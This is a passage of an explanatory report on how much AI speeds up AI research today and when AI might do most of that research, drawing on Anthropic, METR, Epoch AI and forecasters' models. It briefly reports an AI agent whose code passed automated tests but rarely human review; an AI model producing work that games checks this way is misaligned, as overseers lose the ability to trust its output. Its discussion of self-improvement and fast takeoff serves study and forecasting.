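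Most harm would then come from the places where AI is widely used, and developers could not discover some of it in-house. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected users to talk to it for more than a few turns. Most observers also did not foresee the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour *resilience*, meaning institutions' ability to cope with harms that nobody predicted. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

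Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on deployment still leaves some concern about internal use, however, because internal use is a form of deployment. The barriers they expect to slow AI down are also unusually weak inside an AI company. The developer's staff built the model, are eager to use it, and are largely free to do so under the law, whereas a hospital has regulators, anxious patients, and doctors who did not build the model. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how technology spreads, AI research should be one of the first kinds of high-stakes work that people hand over to AI.

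Power could still become concentrated even if progress is slow. *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay, argues that self-improvement is real but will not cause a fast takeoff. It also observes that two or three companies are becoming an oligopoly with access to the best models. Narayanan now says his framework holds unless a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes the future unlike the past. Such a discontinuity would begin inside a developer, so even people who share his forecast have a reason to want to know what internal models can do.

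## How much AI speeds up AI research today

A forecast of automated AI research has to start from how much AI speeds up the research now. Estimates from 2026 range from less than 2 times to about 12 times, in large part because they measure different things. The highest figures are researchers' own estimates of how much more work they get done with AI, while the lower ones describe how much faster AI models improve. Most of the detailed evidence is about one company, Anthropic.

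### Anthropic's figures

Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's code in May 2026, but that share is a poor guide to speed. Claude could write all of the code without saving any time if engineers spent as long instructing and correcting it as they would have spent typing the code themselves. The amount of code each engineer merges (adds to the company's shared codebase) is more informative. For Anthropic's typical engineer, the daily amount was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times the 2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times in the second.

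Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

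In a March 2026 Anthropic poll, 130 employees from its research teams compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the model. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

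Reported speedups have risen quickly. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks), heavy users of Claude reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean of over 3x, according to a thread that wunan quotes on LessWrong. The thread's author suspects that these numbers are inflated. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic staff were informally reporting about 12x by November 2026. Because the figures come from different groups, they are better evidence that reported speedups are rising than of how fast they are rising.

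METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the granularity and framing of the questions. In its own survey of AI users, METR asks about speed and value separately, which matters because someone can finish a task ten times faster even if the task was hardly worth doing. Even so, METR (2026) regards surveys as a flawed complement to other evidence, because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

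### What happened when METR timed programmers

The best reason to distrust self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Experienced programmers worked on open-source software, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. METR also gave a small set of the tasks to an AI agent to complete on its own. The agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review.

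This result describes early 2025, when models were far weaker. When METR repeated the experiment later that year, programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, making them about 1.2 times as fast, and new recruits took 4% less time (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%.

METR believes these figures understate the effect of AI, because many programmers declined to join a study that would make them do some of their work without it. Suppose AI makes half of all programmers three times as fast and the other half only slightly faster. If the first half refuse to join, the study will find only a slight speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* records that METR also could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents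 at once.

The first trial therefore remains good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. But neither trial can show how much AI helped Anthropic's researchers in 2026, because they had better models and far more practice with them than the trials' participants.

### From lines of code to research

In July 2026, Kwa tried to infer researcher uplift from how much code people produce rather than from what they believe. His simplest model treats a researcher's output as a product of two ingredients, code and everything else:

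output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. Kwa sets β, the share of the day spent on code before AI, at one half. This is roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The model assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. If code were a much poorer substitute than this, one might expect an eightfold increase to achieve very little. To check, Kwa used a more general function with an extra number, σ, for how easily code replaces other work. With g for coding uplift, U for researcher uplift and M for the growth in code output, his equations are:

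U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

We know that M is 8, so we can choose a value of σ and solve for the other two. If σ is 2, for instance, the first equation becomes U = (g + 1)/2 and the second becomes g²/U = 8. Together they give a coding uplift of about 4.8 and a researcher uplift of about 2.9. Kwa's results for other values are similar:

| How easily code replaces other work (σ) | Coding uplift (g) | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift (U) |
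|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (hardly at all) | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.8 |
| 1 (the simplest model) | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |
| 3 (very easily) | 4.2 | 95% | 3.1 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because the growth in code output already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, researchers who can code faster will soon have all the code they need and turn to other work. Their code output could then rise eightfold only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would free up most of their day. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding. The extra hours explain part of the eightfold rise, so AI must have increased code output per hour by less.

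The result is steady partly by luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has grown by a factor of about 7.4 (e², where e is the base of natural logarithms), and 8 happens to be close to that. The calculation also rules out the extreme case in which code cannot replace other work. In that case, researchers who gave all their time to other work could at most double it, so they would have no use for more than twice as much code.

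The estimate depends much more on β, which Kwa says is very uncertain. The simplest model gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time on code, and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

The estimated uplift also depends on whether a line of code still accomplishes as much as it used to, since AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten programmers' code was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they used AI as when they worked without it. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls sketchy, is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be. If so, the company's real code output has grown only 4.4 times. Kwa combines this with a model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and gets a researcher uplift of 1.8 to 2.1.

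But he doubts that padding explains most of the growth. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then more than tripled within two quarters, although people who used the newer models did not find them much wordier.

Another problem is that some code written with AI works but has little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to chart the dependencies between tasks in a project, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If AI makes people more than 20 times as fast at such jobs, they can produce a lot of code that is perhaps 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. They may also write too much code because writing it with AI is fun.

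Kwa concludes that researcher uplift at Anthropic from coding agents is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. If AI also made researchers' other work 1.3 times as fast, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. His colleague Nate Rush gives more weight to the objections. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, real code output has grown only about 2.5 times. In Kwa's simplest model, that gives an uplift of 1.6. Anthropic could narrow this disagreement by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of their new code they end up using.

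### From faster researchers to faster research

Greenblatt's formula (researcher uplift to the power 0.55, times compute growth to the power 0.45) converts these estimates into an overall research speedup. The table holds compute constant to show only the effect of AI's help.

| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Overall research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Rush's discounts for long and low-value code | 1.6 | 1.3 |
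| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Square root of 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Uplift needed to double the overall pace | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Informal reports by Anthropic staff, November 2026 | 12 | 3.9 |

In April 2026, Anthropic said AI had fallen "well short" of doubling the company's overall pace of progress, only weeks after its staff had reported a fourfold gain. Under the formula, that pace could easily have less than doubled if the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold, as Anthropic believed.

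Kwa does not find a speedup of 1.8 reassuring. By Greenblatt's formula, AI would have to automate more than 90% of coding before the overall pace of research doubled, so a company that waited for a doubling before taking precautions would act late. Kwa says compute is also tripling every year, which by the same formula is enough on its own to make research about 1.6 times as fast each year. With eight times as much compute in two years and a researcher uplift of 3.5, a company's research would go about five times as fast as with today's compute and no AI.

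### Has AI progress as a whole sped up?

Researchers can also check whether the models themselves are improving faster. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so models can be compared even if they haven't all taken the same tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

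The best score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. In Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026, this later rise follows a straight line. If AI-assisted research had recently made progress much faster, the line should have bent upwards. On that trend, the top score would have been 164.5 by mid-August 2026, but the record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had set in June. That shortfall is within the normal range of variation.

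The earlier jump also shows that progress can accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI connects the jump with several changes that happened within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power for each answer. WeirdML, one of the four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 report, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

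Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has shown a higher trend since its Mythos models. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, explains that results from the two versions are not directly comparable because few scores link the internal tests with the public ones.

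Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a considerable speedup from AI, but one below 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, although it considered a true figure above 2x plausible. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the company's main indicators.

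The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

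METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Globaia notes that METR's figure is higher than the one in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

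When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because the index scored Anthropic's older models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Epoch's scores suggest that catching up also contributed. Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic had been behind OpenAI on this index since September 2024 and only regained the lead in June 2026. Epoch's trend follows the best model from any company, so it would not show a speedup at a company that was still catching up. The comparison is rough. No Claude model in Epoch's data beat the June score before September, and extending the second period to September lowers the speedup to 1.3.

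Anthropic's acceleration and Epoch's straight line are compatible, because Epoch's data end on 1 September and don't include the Mythos models or any unreleased models. But if AI were already doubling the pace of research at every leading company, Epoch's line would probably have bent by then. The evidence is stronger for a recent speedup at Anthropic than for one across the industry.

AI may not have caused all of the speedup, even at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's simplest model gives the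 same figure, but both estimates are very uncertain, so the match may be a coincidence.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

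Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger researcher uplift than Greenblatt's formula suggests. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute, and AI's help with research does not speed up that part. To double progress overall, researchers must therefore improve their algorithms about 2 to 3 times as fast.
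2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments stays on its usual path, researcher uplift must be the square of this number, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, keeping it up might require an uplift of about 10.

An uplift of 10 is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain reported by Anthropic's staff. But under Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold gain would make overall progress nearly four times as fast, which is too fast to fit METR's estimate. So whether the staff are exaggerating depends on which conversion is right.

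### What would settle the question

Programmers are reluctant to join a study that makes them work without AI, so METR has tried giving every participant AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

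This compares working with one model to working with another, not to working unaided. But METR could run similar trials with progressively older models and multiply the results. If three such comparisons each gave 1.8, the newest model would make people almost six times as fast as the oldest one. The trials would need a wider range of tasks, because AI is especially good at tasks a computer can score, such as making a script run faster. For open-ended research, experienced researchers could grade the results without knowing which model was used. Ordinary benchmarks are becoming less useful for this purpose. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

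Even if researcher uplift could be measured perfectly, people would still disagree about how to convert it into overall speedup. A company could avoid the conversion by measuring, every few months, how much compute it needs to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If that amount once took a year to fall by two thirds and now takes six months, the company's algorithms are improving twice as fast, regardless of how many chips it has bought.

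To find out how much of that is due to AI, the company could give its newest internal model to a random half of its research teams for a few months and compare how much compute each half's discoveries saved. Teams share ideas, so the comparison would probably understate the effect, but it would be better evidence than any survey. The main obstacle is that a company racing its rivals would not want to keep its best model from half of its researchers, and the researchers might refuse to work without it, as METR's programmers did.

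## When AI could do most AI research

Forecasts of when AI will do most AI research range from 2027 to the middle of the century or later. Forecasters disagree about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving, and they mean different things by "most AI research". An AI that can replace a company's programmers may arrive years before one that can also choose which experiments to run, so a forecast of 2028 for the first is compatible with a forecast of 2031 for the second.

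AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates these stages. The Superhuman AI Researcher comes after the Automated Coder and also has the research taste of the best human researcher, which makes the remaining staff obsolete.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

The simplest way to date the Automated Coder comes from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They start with coding uplift and subtract 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. They assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate, and work out when uplift will reach the level of an Automated Coder. If U is the present uplift, T the target and d the doubling time in months, then:

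months to wait = d × log₂((T − 1)/(U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. The uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counted from August 2026, those 21 months put the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
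|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Target of 32 instead of 20 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 instead of 2 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling every 10 months instead of 5 | 4.2 | 42 | Early 2030 |

The forecast depends little on the target, which nobody can observe yet, and more on the present uplift. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring of 2026, but METR's trial with programmers in late 2025 yielded a factor of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

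The doubling time matters a great deal, but the evidence for it is weak. In Anthropic's staff surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthens this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, and then to 5 because Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, think growth has been slower. He argues that exaggeration by the staff would not distort the rate much unless it was getting worse. It may well have been, since staff could become more enthusiastic about AI agents as they spend more of their day with them.

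The full model also accounts for changes in computing power, staff numbers and the speed of research. Its users can estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive from coding uplift, AI companies' revenue or the length of tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs to each himself, and Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

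### Why forecasts from task length vary so much

Earlier versions of the model relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic reports that this rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, close to the longest it could measure with its existing tasks.

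To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster must guess the length of task that an Automated Coder should be able to complete. The table starts from a task length of 16 hours in April 2026 and uses both the recent doubling time of about four months and the older one of seven months.

| Task length an Automated Coder needs | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
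| One working year | Summer 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Ten working years | Autumn 2029 | Spring 2032 |

Reasonable people could defend any row of this table. A finite project length may not even be the right requirement, because work on a company's codebase never ends.

The doubling time may not stay constant either. An AI that reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes could keep working indefinitely, so at some point each doubling should become easier than the one before. Suppose the Automated Coder is ten doublings away and the next one takes four months. If every doubling takes that long, the wait is 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the wait is 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 64. It is hard to tell these cases apart using the data so far. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa observes that changing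 this assumption alone could move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The length of task an AI can complete also depends on the kind of task. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares different kinds of work in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering). He estimates that in March 2026 the time horizon was about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. He thinks it was two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside an AI company than on METR's tasks. The same model might therefore manage a month's work of one kind and half a day's work of another. AIs do better on the easily checked tasks because they can test their own programs and keep improving them, so a bad decision does little lasting damage.

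### A simpler model

Kwa's own model, from February 2026, does without task length. It has 8 inputs instead of the AI Futures Model's 33, and forecasts when AI will do more than 99% of the tasks in AI research and development. Two relationships drive it:

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. C is computing power, S is the efficiency of algorithms, and their product is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1, and v sets how quickly AI moves along the curve. R is research output and L is the number of human researchers. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and compute help. L is divided by 1 − f because people work only on the tasks AI can't do. Once AI does 90% of the tasks, each remaining task gets ten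 times as many people. More research output raises S, which raises f again. A further input, β, sets how much harder improvements in S become to find as S grows.

The median date in Kwa's simulations is 2032, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose AI could do half of the tasks in January 2026, the top of Kwa's range, and that a 20-fold gain in effective compute takes it to 73%. Further 20-fold gains would take it to 88%, 95%, 98% and just over 99%. Kwa assumes that algorithms improve fivefold a year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and each 20-fold gain takes about 14 months. AI would then pass 99% during 2031. In the simulations, growth in chips also slows after 2029, which delays the date, while automation speeds up research, which brings it forward.

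Kwa deliberately made several cautious assumptions. In his model, AI never does all of the work, and having better research taste than people gives it no extra advantage. He spent only about 15 hours on the model and does not put much weight on the exact year. But he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His own model gave a date after 2036 only when he assumed both that automation increases slowly as AI improves and that improvements become much harder to find.

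### Probabilities, targets and surveys

Greenblatt's forecasts use a milestone from Ajeya Cotra called parity, the point at which the leading AI company's research would suffer less from losing all its human researchers than from going back to the AI of 2020. In the spring of 2026, Redwood Research put Greenblatt's probability of parity by the end of 2028 at 30%. His median for parity was early 2031, and Cotra's was early 2030. He gave full automation about a 26% chance by the end of 2028, up from around 15% earlier. By full automation, he means that losing every human researcher would slow the work by only about 5%. In a mid-2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, he still expected full automation in about 2030 or 2031.

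Greenblatt and Clark disagree mainly about how much of AI research is routine engineering. Their definitions explain little of the gap between Greenblatt's figures and the 60% that Clark gave for the same date, because Clark's AI that builds its own successor is close to what Greenblatt calls full automation.

Some developers have set target dates for automating AI research. OpenAI wanted an AI research "intern" by September 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a target of March 2028 for a true automated researcher. Such targets are better evidence of what a company will spend money on than of what it will achieve. Anthropic went further and predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected that prediction to be clearly falsified by mid-2027. Google DeepMind has been more reserved. In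 October 2026 it judged that its Gemini 4 Argon model had reached neither of its warning thresholds for automating or accelerating AI research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing them before the end of 2027.

Sceptics seldom publish a date for automated AI research, so the most distant forecasts available are for broader milestones. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median respondent expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The median was 2116 when the survey asked about automating every occupation, which is almost the same question. AI Futures Project takes the gap as a sign that most respondents had not thought hard about the matter. They also answered before the current generation of models existed. Lifland, of AI Futures Project, also considers a long delay possible. In December 2025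 his median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032, but he left a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Most of these forecasts predate METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. He had also given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world without any AI. Every author now thinks that point will probably come during 2027.

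The forecasters reached 2027 in several ways. Extending recent gains in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The forecasters also ran their full model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date in those runs is February 2027.

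This last method is somewhat suspect because if a model considered the observed speedup very unlikely, the model is probably wrong in some way, and the few runs that match the observation may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues describe their search for the mistake as highly preliminary. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later.

The simpler extrapolations also depend heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure for Anthropic's total acceleration were 1.3. AI would then account for a speedup of about 1.24, barely more than the figure for May, and there would be little reason to revise the August forecasts.

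Tadepalli (2026) makes a related objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article, but became less comfortable with them. METR had ruled out only training compute as a main cause of the acceleration, and Tadepalli thinks extra compute for experiments is a likely one. If he is right, Anthropic's researchers are getting more done partly because they can run more experiments, and the acceleration is weaker evidence of how close AI is to replacing them.

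Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks forecasters are right to expect automation sooner than they did before, and that many should have revised their dates months earlier, but he worries that some are overreacting.

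| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Company prefers AI researchers alone to the best people without AI | Probably during 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's uplift inputs, August 2026 | Company prefers losing its human engineers to losing AI for coding | May 2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI can build its successor without people | 60% by end of 2028 |
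| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | Company prefers losing its human researchers to going back to 2020 AI | 30% by end of 2028; median early 2031 |
| Kwa, February 2026 | AI does over 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| AI academics, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |

### Research taste

Different assumptions about AI's research taste explain much of the gap between a forecast of 2027 and one in the 2030s. In the AI Futures Model, the time from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher depends mainly on how good AI's taste is when coding is automated and how fast that taste improves. In early 2026, Greenblatt thought AI's taste was quite bad in many fields and was improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks.

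His own trials illustrate the difference. He gave AI agents two large software projects, with an hour or two of written guidance, and judged that they completed between three and twelve months of useful work. On an AI research task where people had already found the easy improvements, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. They struggled to find good ideas and decide which were worth pursuing, and they spent most of their time adjusting details.

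Companies may be able to train research taste directly. Greenblatt suggests giving a model a few chips and rewarding it for making a small language model learn faster, then repeating this with many similar problems. AI research suits such training because researchers can see partial progress and separate improvements usually add up. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that some of the most valuable discoveries do not fit into a small exercise. For example, researchers had to run many costly experiments to find the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. Greenblatt thinks deep insights matter less in machine learning than in mathematics, and that what AI mostly lacks is practical intuition about experiments. He expects the transfer of skills from small exercises to real research to be fairly good, "but not amazing".

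Anthropic's next-step test partly supports both of them. The best model won 64% of the comparisons where the researcher had gone wrong, but models won only about 20% where the researcher had chosen well. If both rates apply to the same model, it would win most comparisons only if researchers went wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions. So the model might be valuable for advising a researcher who is stuck, but a company would probably be worse off letting it make every choice.

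P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, has found more favourable evidence. In August, Lifland and colleagues described its preliminary, unpublished results, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves in response. But P-Zero used tasks whose results can be checked, and AI usually does best on tasks of that kind.

The same qualification applies to the experiment in which AI agents at Anthropic outdid two human researchers on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment themselves, working a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a score to aim at. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such score and gave up on sensible ideas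 too soon.

These results suggest that AI makes better choices when it can quickly find out whether it was right. Poor choices delay automation more when mistakes are expensive, because a company can let an AI try a thousand small experiments but not a thousand full training runs. Greenblatt points out that fast engineers with mediocre taste would already speed up AI research a lot, because much of the progress comes from fairly uninteresting work. Poor taste may therefore delay the replacement of the last human researchers more than it delays the point at which AI does most of the work.

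### How well forecasters have done

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. By August, Lifland and colleagues had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. The gap counts less against the forecast because Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had presented the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that actual progress would probably be slower.

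But one of the forecasts behind that average was far off. Second Thoughts noted that, by the authors' estimate in February, AI's speedup of research was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the overall grade. This was partly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Then in November they calculated that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. The speedup may really have jumped in 2026, but such a large swing also suggests that nobody can measure it well.

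The group's forecasts have also moved back and forth. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, more because the group changed its methods than because of new evidence. By April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Cotra's forecasts have moved further, though for different milestones. In 2020, her median date for AI that could transform the world was 2050.

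Other forecasters have recently expected progress to be too slow. Tom Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. AI Futures Project reports that with newer data, the same model predicts a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon to be only about 4 times longer on easily checked programming tasks than on METR's tasks, rather than 20 times. Some forecasts have also been too early. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI in 2010. The recent errors are a reason to distrust very late dates, but they are weaker evidence for 2027, because AI can improve quickly at easily checked tasks while its research taste lags.

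### What would change their minds

Kokotajlo's August inputs imply a coding uplift of about 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November, which could be checked fairly soon. If careful trials in mid-2027 still found an uplift near 2, the doubling time would have to be much longer than he assumed, and his date would move into the 2030s. The November forecast will fail more visibly if AI companies still depend on their human researchers at the end of 2027. Before then, Anthropic could provide evidence for or against that forecast by publishing how much compute its staff have used for experiments. If that amount grew unusually fast in 2026, Tadepalli's explanation would become more plausible.

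For Greenblatt, the most important evidence would be an AI that used expensive experiments as efficiently as the best human researchers. In early 2026, he thought this was at least several years away at the current rate of progress. If newer models did it in 2027, he would have reason to make his forecast dates much earlier.

Sceptics such as Narayanan should be most impressed if AI models succeed at work that no program can score. Kirgis and colleagues could repeat their six-day research projects with the newest models and have experts grade the papers without knowing which ones an AI had written. Good marks across many subjects would remove much of the case for thinking that research has a slow part only people can do. If the models kept failing while their benchmark scores rose, that would support the sceptics.

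## How fast AI would improve once it does the research

If AI takes over all the work of improving AI, the speed of progress will depend on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Most takeoff forecasts weigh these effects with a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general.

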